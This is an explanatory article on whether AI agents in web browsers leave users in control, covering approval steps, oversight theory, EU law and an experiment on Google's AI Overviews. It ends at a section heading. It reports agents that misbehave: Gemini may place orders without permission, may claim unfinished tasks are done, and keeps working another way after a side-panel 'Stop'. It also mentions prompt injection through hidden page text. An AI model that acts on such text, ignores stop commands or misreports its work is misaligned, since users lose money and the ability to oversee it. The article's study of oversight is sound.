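# Do AI agents in web browsers leave people in control of their decisions?

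## What browser agents do and where the user can step in

A web browser fetches and displays pages, and until recently the user did everything else, including searching, reading, comparing and clicking. Since 2025 several companies have built large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into browsers or attached them as extensions. These models can summarise web pages, answer questions about them, and suggest what to look at or do next. In some products they can also click, type and move between pages for the user. An AI system that does this is a browser agent.

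ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched for Mac computers on 21 October 2025, put all of this into one window. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list a sidebar that summarises the open page, a home page that suggests what to do next, and an "agent mode" that could research a meal plan, write the shopping list and fill a grocery cart. Atlas has since closed, but other products still do the same things.

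### One purchase, done three ways

Someone buying a couch without AI searches, opens a few shops' websites, rules out couches that are too wide or too expensive, compares the rest, picks one and fills in the order form. The buyer makes decisions at every step, including some that hardly feel like decisions, such as which sites to open and when to stop scrolling.

A browser that answers questions can compare products for a buyer. Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's example prompts for its Chrome extension include a request to compare "the three couches I have open" on size, material, returns policy and delivery time. The buyer has chosen the couches and the criteria, and will choose the winner, but the software selects which figures to take from each page and what to leave out. A less specific question leaves more of the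 decision to the software. In TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, the reviewer opened a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide and asked for the best Saturday afternoon. ChatGPT returned a single itinerary, with reasons. If the tabs had shown couches and the question had been "which should I buy?", the software would also have chosen the criteria and how much each one counted, leaving the buyer to accept or reject its recommendation.

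Unlike answers, suggestions appear without the user asking for them. Microsoft's Edge browser has a feature called Journeys that sorts a user's browsing history into projects and adds a summary and proposed next steps to each (Jungco, *Microsoft Retires 'Copilot Mode' as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*, 2026). A half-finished purchase can therefore resurface days later. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, offers follow-up actions and related questions after a request, as a tester found in IBM's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*. The couch buyer may ignore every such prompt and formally still makes each decision, but the software influences which questions come up next and which never do. This influence is harder to notice than a slanted answer because the buyer can't see which suggestions are missing.

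When the browser acts, the user might write only "find me a grey three-seater under $900 and get it ready to order". The agent then chooses the shops, search terms and filters, and decides how many results to open. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that Gemini, the AI model built into the Chrome browser, "will choose which sites to use". The vendor's instructions for shopping with Comet, reproduced by Ecommerce Guide, describe a similar process. The user describes the product. Comet searches across retailers, condenses the reviews, presents the best matches, fills the cart and enters the shipping and payment details. The user then checks the order and clicks "buy". The user sets the goal and gives the final consent, but the software determines the choice set, meaning the options the user sees before deciding.

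How much the agent decides depends a good deal on how the user words the request. A buyer who names four shops and asks for every couch under the limit, sorted by price, makes several decisions that the buyer in the example left to the agent.

### How an agent works through a page

A browser agent consists of a language model and the ordinary program code around it, which Iqbal (2026) calls the harness in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. The harness gives the model the user's request and a view of the current page. The model plans and names one next action, such as typing "grey three-seater" into the search box. The harness carries out the action and gives the model a fresh view of the changed page. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the user.

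The model's view of the page can be text, a picture or both. The text can be the page's own code, but that is long. In *Building Browser Agents*, a report on a year of running a commercial agent, Vardanyan (2025) describes a single form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page meant for screen readers. The same field takes only two entries there, a heading and a text box with the reference number 39. To fill it in, the model issues a command to type certain words into element 39. The tree has gaps, though, because many sites leave buttons unlabelled.

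A model working from a screenshot has to choose where on the image to click. This is similar to what a person does, and the screenshot shows layout that the code obscures, but small targets are hard to click accurately. When Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025, it behaved like an agent working from screenshots and sometimes spent several minutes failing to pick the right day in a calendar. Models have improved since then. Iqbal describes the same two kinds of view a year later.

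Some websites now offer tools that an agent can call directly, for instance to update a shopping cart, so it relies less on the visible page. These tools follow a proposed standard called WebMCP. ChatGPT's desktop app can use them, and an arrow in the address bar turns blue while it does. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that the tools may offer functions that the page itself lacks, so a user who watches only for clicks could miss some of the agent's actions.

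As the loop runs, the model makes many small choices without telling the couch buyer, such as whether to keep the results in the shop's "recommended" order or sort them by price, and whether to open the listing for a couch with no stated depth. The model may also read text on the page that is invisible to the buyer. Such text can be used for prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text on a page as an instruction from its user.

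Browsers already had safeguards for risky actions, but Iqbal points out that they were designed for a human behind each action. A site must ask before it uses the camera, certain operations require a real click, and the address bar shows whose page the user is on. When an agent does the clicking, the person these checks were meant for is no longer the one acting, so the makers of browser agents have had to add new points where the user can step in.

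### Before, during and after the task

The user can first step in at plan review. A Chrome user describes the task, reads Gemini's plan and presses "Start Task" only if the plan looks right. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar step in its older side panel. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan names the websites Claude may visit and the approach it will follow, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a question or two, then begins without showing a plan. Plan review helps the user catch misunderstandings, such as a wrong date or city. It is less useful for catching a poor selection, because the agent writes the plan before it has looked at any couches.

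The user can next step in at a confirmation request, when the agent pauses to ask whether it may take an action. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the documentation for ChatGPT's extension under its earlier name, describes a prompt for each new website, which the user can answer for the current chat or permanently. Permission to enter a site does not cover actions on it that need their own confirmation. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a guide to a browser that runs on OpenAI's own computers, OpenAI promises a separate request before steps that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially or legally. Google's list of actions that need confirmation includes sending messages, submitting forms and changing data. For Copilot, the assistant in Edge, Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* lists buying, booking, sending an email and deleting a calendar event.

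All of these triggers respond to possible harm, so none of them alerts the user when an agent narrows forty couches to one. Claude's manual mode comes closest to an exception. It asks before each action, so it would stop before the click that opens one product rather than another, but the user would be judging only that click, without reviewing the shortlist. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, the software reviews each action for safety and notifies the user only when something needs approval.

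In watch mode, the user follows the agent's actions live and can interrupt. Atlas required this on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, where the agent paused to make sure the user was watching, as OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains. Microsoft likewise has Copilot ask the user to monitor the work or take control on higher-risk sites such as banks and email. On most other pages watching is voluntary, yet the makers rely on it heavily. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". But the products also let the user stop watching while the agent works. 9to5Google (2026) notes that the user can visit other sites while Gemini works in its own tab, and ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user has shut the computer.

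In a takeover, the user takes control from the agent, does some steps by hand and may then return the task. Chrome has a "Take over task" button for this. Gemini may also prompt the user to take over, for example to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. However, Google warns that Gemini might still mistakenly place an order without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for its actions, including purchases. The handover can also fail, as in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, where the cloud browser prompted the reviewer to step in while the interface was frozen.

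Pressing "Stop" does not always end an agent's task. Google also runs an agent called Gemini Spark, which can use the person's own Chrome or a remote browser. If the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel while Spark is browsing, Gemini tries to continue another way, possibly in the remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different "Stop" in Spark's text box.

The user's remaining option is to check the result afterwards, which requires a trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Edge saves Copilot's screenshots with the conversation for up to 30 days. Chrome puts an icon beside the sites in the browsing history that Gemini visited, whereas Atlas left the agent's pages out of the history. The agent's closing message cannot replace a trace, since Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it is not. The buyer can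 see from a trace that the agent opened two shops, but not what a third shop had in stock. If the order is non-refundable, checking the trace also comes too late to reverse it.

### The products in December 2026

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the last day of its Atlas browser would be 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as a reshuffle and not a retreat, which fits what followed. On 15 October OpenAI gave the extension a Chat mode, which reads the open tabs, and a Work mode, which can also operate them. The desktop app gives access to the cloud browser and also has a built-in browser, where "you and ChatGPT can see the same page" (OpenAI, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop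 app*). Microsoft had made a similar change in May, when it retired Copilot Mode as a separate setting and built the features into Edge. Anthropic announced the general release of Claude in Chrome on 26 August.

Comet still works as an ordinary browser. Perplexity lets organisations choose between consent case by case and an "Always Allow" option that lets the assistant act without confirmation. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, individual users can browse themselves, allow the assistant once or allow it to act automatically, and they can see a record of each step.

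| Product | Maker | Main approval settings | At the point of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | Case by case, or "Always Allow" | Comet pauses for permission, according to ICAI |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google | Plan review, then requests at sensitive steps | Gemini may ask the user to take over |
| Copilot in Edge | Microsoft | Strict asks on every site, Balanced on unfamiliar ones, Light on few | Copilot asks for attention and supervision |
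| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | Manual, automatic, or no approvals at all | Anthropic prohibits purchases in every mode |
| ChatGPT's Chrome extension | OpenAI | A request for each new site, unless the user always allows it | The user can tell it to stop before submitting |
| ChatGPT desktop app | OpenAI | A request before ChatGPT interacts with a site | ChatGPT asks for confirmation |

Published accounts differ on whether Claude can make purchases. 9to5Mac reports that it asks the user before buying something, while Anthropic's guide lists purchases among the actions it can't take even with permission.

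### The last click

Leaving the final step to the user can leave them little to decide. In an early test for Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, reporter Nicholas De Leon asked Atlas, Comet and Edge to book a Saturday table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson. Comet first searched in the Caribbean, and Edge needed a second attempt. All three eventually chose the same restaurant, Blanco, and left De Leon to enter his contact details and finalise the booking.

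De Leon could have refused each time, so by the usual standard he was in control. But he had not seen the restaurants that the software passed over, and he had not said what would make one better than another. He lives in Tucson, so he could judge the choice from what he already knew. A visitor would have had only a name, a rating and a button. A person can make the final click without having made the decision, and the question is how often that happens and how anyone could tell.

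## Theory: what meaningful control requires and how it can be measured

De Leon could veto the restaurant but had little other say. Whether a veto amounts to control depends on how control is defined, a question philosophers, lawyers and engineers had worked on long before browsers contained agents. Many of them now use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments in that debate agreed that humans should keep such control but had trouble defining it.

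### Tracking and tracing

Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in their influential paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. A person can be present and able to press something, yet have too little information or too few options to influence what matters. Their example is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

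The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Their theory holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise, and if that process was their own. A phobia can prevent someone from responding to such reasons, and brainwashing can produce actions through a process that isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to whole systems of people and machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

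Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The test is whether the system would have changed course accordingly if the person's reasons or the facts had been different. A system can get good results without tracking. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

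A browser agent can have the same flaw. Suppose the couch buyer has a dog and asks for washable covers, and the agent picks the shop's most heavily promoted grey couch, which happens to have them. The buyer is satisfied, but the agent would have picked that couch for anyone. A tester could detect this by changing the request and seeing whether the choice changes, but not from a single booking like De Leon's.

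Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use meet two conditions. They must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and they must recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The paper describes a case in which no one meets both conditions, because the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Browser agents risk a similar split between knowledge and responsibility, since Google holds Chrome users responsible for Gemini's actions but knows far more than they do about how Gemini fails.

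The account leaves open the moral question of whose reasons are relevant. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad aims. An agent that favoured shops paying its maker a commission would respond to human reasons, but not to the buyer's. To ask whether browser users keep control, one therefore has to stipulate that the user's reasons count.

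*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a different objection, which is that a person's reasons sometimes favour no single option. Tracking assumes that a system can identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. But when shopping, people often face choices such as one between a more comfortable couch and a cheaper one, where neither is better overall. An agent that picks either couch respects the buyer's reasons, but it also makes a choice that those reasons left open. For many people, making that choice is the part of shopping that feels most like their own decision.

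### What an overseer needs

A more practical account comes from a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
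- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person actually wants to do the job properly.

The first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, so the paper summarises effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and leaves open how much is enough in a given setting.

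Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an option that only seems to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. The side-panel "Stop" button that doesn't cancel a Gemini Spark task is close to a pseudo-option. Most confirmation requests do let people refuse, but don't give them enough information to judge whether they should. The couch buyer, for example, can refuse but doesn't know what else was for sale.

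*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework, splits the knowledge condition into two requirements. Signs of trouble must be available to the overseer in time, and the overseer must be able to notice them. Browser agents can fail the first requirement, because an agent that reads a page's code may have access to private information that the page never displays. For *PrivWeb* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 15 people who already used such agents or similar ones and found that many had no clear idea what data the software collected or shared. The group was small and almost entirely male. It was also unusually experienced, so ordinary users probably know less.

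Sterz and colleagues warn that role conflicts can make the fourth condition hard to meet, as when a manager who must hire the best candidates also has to police the hiring software for unfairness. Browser users face a milder conflict. They don't want their agent to go wrong, but someone who wants a couch ordered before dinner is also supposed to slow things down whenever something looks odd.

People may partly sense when they lack meaningful control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. A browser user who lacks meaningful control may not notice if the "Allow" button works, because they still see a decision to make.

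### Why monitoring is hard

People find it very hard to keep their attention on a machine that nearly always works. The classic paper on this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people mainly to watch the system and take over when it fails, but Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

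According to the vigilance studies that the paper draws on, even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and it takes time to understand what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to do this.

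If a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, even an attentive person can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called overseeing such a computer "an impossible task", because the overseer can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was there to replace.

This argument applies only partly to browsers. A user who presses "Take over task" halfway through a booking faces the operator's problem, with several pages open and no way of knowing how the agent reached them. But most bookings, unlike a chemical reaction, can wait a few minutes. The argument is weakest for matters of taste, because buyers know better than any model what would look right in their living room. It is much stronger for facts that an agent has gathered from forty pages the user will never open.

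*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents in general. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging every step, and agents produce material faster than anyone can review it. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, and long reliance on the software weakens the skills needed to check it. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers supervising coding tools. The concern about lost skills may apply less to someone who books two trips a year and has little skill to lose.

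Bainbridge proposed that the computer work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend adding friction at chosen points. Both proposals give up some of the speed people use agents for.

### Relying on the right answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to attend to something else. After a long run without trouble, this can become what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". So if an agent improves from 90% to 99% correct, its user may become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

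The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. Telling people to trust the software less would only replace the first mistake with the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. It separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

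Simple agreement is a poor measure of reliance. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, someone who agrees with the software may have thought the same all along. Researchers therefore often record a first answer, show the advice, and record a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for the cases in which one of the two sides was right at the start:

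- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. High average accuracy can hide either habit. For example, a person who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time.

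These ratios require a correct answer and an initial opinion from the user. A couch buyer often has neither, because no couch is objectively correct and the buyer delegated the search to avoid forming an opinion on forty of them. The ratios are better suited to checkable details, such as whether the couch fits through the door, than to the choice of couch.

### What European law requires

Two European laws make some of these ideas legal duties, though neither helps the couch buyer much. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.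 This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by knowledge and power.

"High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and uses in listed fields such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Shopping, restaurant bookings and page summaries are not on the list, so an ordinary consumer browser agent falls outside Article 14. But an employer who used the same agent to rank job applicants could well be operating a high-risk system.

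Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The timing makes no difference for a consumer's shopping agent. The dates in force are in the Act's current consolidated text.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention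 and contest the decision.

Article 22 is about decisions that organisations make about people, and the standard example is a computer refusing an online credit application. A shopping agent, by contrast, makes decisions on behalf of its user. If an agent fills in a loan form and the lender's software turns the applicant down, Article 22 can apply to the lender's refusal, but it doesn't obviously cover the agent's choice of lender. One could argue that an agent's order has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but the user's final click would count against calling the decision solely automated.

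In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender takes the final step. The same reasoning would fit a buyer who merely confirms an agent's selection, although buying a couch rarely affects anyone as much as a loan does.

### The hidden choice set

Neither law addresses the options that an agent leaves out, which are a central concern of *The Evolution of Digital Search*, by Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues from Microsoft and Yale (2026). In a conventional search, the user scans a list of links, compares sources and decides. *The Evolution of Digital Search* argues that this closeness to the information gives users a natural check on errors and manipulation. When an agent evaluates and filters the options first, the user may never see most of them. In the paper's words,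 "the choice set from search becomes hidden", and the user loses that check.

One objection is that people didn't see every option before browser agents either. Search engines have always ranked some shops above others, and Rothschild and colleagues themselves say that ranking determined attention and attention drove outcomes. A travel agent who is asked for three hotels also leaves out the rest, and few people would say that this takes away the customer's control. A browser agent might even examine more couches than a patient buyer would.

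Filtering predates browser agents, but filters differ in how easily a person can get past them. A search page shows that there are more results, and the user can scroll, skip an advert or try other words. If an agent recommends a single couch, the user can't tell from the recommendation how many others came close. A travel agent learns the tastes of regular clients and risks losing those clients after a bad holiday. Whether a browser agent has comparable knowledge and incentives depends on its design and on who pays for it.

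Filters also differ in what they favour. Rothschild and colleagues report that AI agents buying in simulated markets had a strong bias towards early offers, which rewarded sellers for speed over quality. The researchers leave open how much of this bias came from the particular models and prompts. They also note that delegation no longer saves time if the user has to inspect every option. The practical comparison is therefore between what the agent shows a person and what the same person would have seen in an ordinary search.

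### Six measures

Philosophical conditions don't come with units, but researchers can count things that bear on them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong or harmful actions stopped, divided by all wrong or harmful actions | Knowledge and attention |
| False refusal rate | Correct, harmless actions stopped, divided by all correct, harmless actions | Ability to tell good from bad |
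| Options seen | Number of options on the user's screen before the decision, compared with an ordinary search | The choice set |
| Match with own choice | Share of cases in which the agent's result is what the person would have chosen alone | Tracking of the user's reasons |
| Ability to reverse | Share of actions the user can undo, with the time and money it takes | Power to change the outcome |
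| Sense of control | Ratings on a questionnaire | How control feels |

The table omits the approval rate, although it is the easiest number to collect. A hypothetical example shows why it was left out. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and three users each approve 980 and refuse 20.

| Illustration | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
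|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| Cleo | 0 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

Ana and Cleo have identical approval rates, although Ana stopped everything harmful and Cleo stopped none of it, so the approval rate alone can't measure control. The catch rate alone can also mislead, because a user who refused all 1,000 requests would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, similarly argues that an error-checking test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people find.

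Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into one number for how well a person tells harmful from harmless requests:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would make the result infinite, so researchers add half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, Ana scores about 5.3, Ben about 2.3 and Cleo roughly zero, the score that random refusals would produce.

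A separate number, the criterion, describes how readily a person refuses requests. It matters for judging designs because a red warning on every request might raise the catch rate only by making users refuse more of everything, which would leave d′ unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to traces, examining whether longer ones make errors harder to detect or just make reviewers more inclined to reject. The reviewers in that study are language models, so its results don't describe people, but the same analysis would work for human reviewers.

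This calculation requires knowing which requests were harmful. Ordinary usage logs rarely contain that information, so experimenters plant errors. The calculation also treats all harms alike, although an unwanted $5,000 order is much worse than an unwanted newsletter.

How many options a person sees is easier to measure than to interpret. A buyer who sees forty couches may be no better off than one who sees five well-chosen ones. A low number is a concern mainly when the buyer would have preferred one of the missing options.

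Comparing the agent's result with the person's own choice measures control directly, but nobody can make the same decision twice from a fresh start. Researchers can instead record a choice before the agent begins, or randomly assign people to search alone or delegate and then compare the two groups. The comparison has to test whether the result matches what the person asked for, because an agent can finish a task without doing that. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes task completion from "faithful enactment". In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, which a log would have recorded as a letter written and sent.

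Only eleven of those senders said at the end that they still wanted to cancel, so some of the others may have changed their minds. A mismatch is therefore not always a failure. An agent may find a couch that the buyer likes better than any they would have found alone. Showing people both results afterwards and asking which they prefer would help distinguish a good discovery from a substitution, although the agent's choice may already have influenced their answer.

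Whether a person can reverse an agent's action depends partly on how the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, contrasts single clicks with commands sent directly to a program. Commands are often easier to log and inspect, but one command can do the work of many clicks, so a mistake can affect more. A single click may also confirm something destructive. Testers therefore need to try undoing the action, such as by cancelling the order or recalling the message, and record the time, effort and money it takes.

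Sense of control is the easiest of the six to measure and the easiest to overinterpret, because people can feel in control without having much control. Zhang and colleagues built a browser tool that flags private information and lets users withhold it from an agent. In a trial with 14 people, the tool strengthened their sense of agency and lowered the privacy risk they perceived. In a separate technical test, its average detection accuracy was 75.4%. The participants' ratings were useful evidence of how the tool felt to use, but not of what it had failed to flag.

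## Field experiments and browsing records: how AI answers change what people look at

Someone who asks Google how deep a couch should be will often get an AI Overview, Google's version of a summary that an AI model writes from web pages. It usually appears above the ordinary results and links to some of its sources. The searcher can read it and stop, open a source to check it, or scroll down to the other results. Browsing records show which of these people do. This gives some evidence about whether people see their options and know enough to choose between them, both of which control requires. Most of the records cover software that only answers questions and leaves the user to act.

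### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries on its results pages, keep people from visiting other websites. Researchers outside Google can't control what Google sends to users, so Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that changed the results pages on participants' computers. The extension recorded searches, clicks and visits. For some participants, it also removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing.

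Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their recent history had to show that they did more on the computer than fill in surveys. The study included 1,065 people, who each took part for two weeks. The software randomly assigned 396 to a control group that saw Google as usual and 374 to a group that never saw AI Overviews. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, a version of Google Search in which people converse with Gemini. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), was to recruit about 1,500 people, but their pilots suggested that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

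The main comparison covers only searches for which Google produced an AI Overview, whether or not the participant saw it. It measures organic clicks, which are clicks on links to outside websites, excluding adverts. The April 2026 working paper reports 0.38 organic clicks per search when people saw the overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. A June revision changed the figures slightly. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revision's headline percentages, and the trade publication PPC Land reports the details.

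| Searches that produced an AI Overview | April working paper | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no organic click, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Searches with no organic click, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Fall in organic clicks caused by the overview | 38% | 39.8% |
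| Rise in searches with no organic click | 33% | 34.5% |

For searches that produced no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April paper). This makes it unlikely that the extension affected behaviour in some other way. Both groups made about the same number of searches and clicked on about the same number of adverts. Across all searches, the control group made about a fifth fewer organic clicks per search than the other group (0.52 compared with 0.64).

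The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview would have appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google decides where to put each overview, so some of this contrast may be due to the kinds of questions people asked. According to PPC Land, the June revision also separates searches by purpose. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks to searches for information, which were 71% of the total. For searches aimed at a transaction, which were 12%, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So AI Overviews probably lead a couch buyer who asks whether linen is practical with a dog to open fewer pages, but the experiment doesn't show whether they have the same effect on a search like "buy grey three-seater".

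The groups with and without AI Overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal warned in an interview with Seufert (*Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*) that people answered the survey only after two weeks and may have forgotten small gains in convenience. Google has argued that the overviews mostly remove low-value visits. The June revision found no sign of this, since the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened and were equally likely to leave within seconds or press the back button.

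More than 95% of both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Agarwal's explanation is that people use whatever is at the top of the page, and are just as happy with links when the overview isn't there. If that is right, many users read the summary because it comes first, without deciding to read it instead of a website. Sen added in the same interview that the researchers swapped the two groups after the first two weeks and got consistent results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on who was in which group.

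### What random assignment adds

It would be simpler to compare searches that show an overview with searches that don't, but the two kinds of search differ in other ways. Google tends to write overviews for questions, and people with a quick question might leave without clicking anyway. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) compared 18 participants before and after they got a new tool, but something else could have changed during the three weeks of the study. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so a large difference in clicks must come from the overview.

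A simpler comparison, between searches with and without an overview in the control group alone, gives results close to the experiment's. People in that group averaged 0.38 organic clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 40%, compared with 38% in the experiment. For searches that ended without a click, the gap was 22 percentage points, somewhat higher than the experiment's 18. Without the experiment, nobody could have known how accurate the simpler comparison was.

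Participants in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many of them uninstalled the extension or used another one to get around the redirection, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. They probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the true ratings may be even lower. They may also have been less interested in opening websites, which would make the drop in clicks look too large. In addition, a conversation in AI Mode can contain several questions, but Agarwal and Sen count it as one search, which if anything raises the number of clicks per search. They call the results exploratory for these reasons. The results are also weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode for themselves.

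Two studies of Google's rollout of AI Overviews suggest that the effect varies between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. After AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. These effects are much smaller than those Agarwal and Sen found, partly because most English Wikipedia traffic comes from outside the United States and because Google showed overviews for only some searches.

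Google lets AI Overviews cite ordinary communities on the discussion site Reddit but not adult ones, so Zhang and Cui (2026) used the adult communities as a comparison in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The later arrival of AI Mode largely erased this gain for content based on personal experience. A summary can evidently lead people to a source as well as replace it, and a couch buyer who wants to hear from owners may still look for them.

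### How often people open the sources

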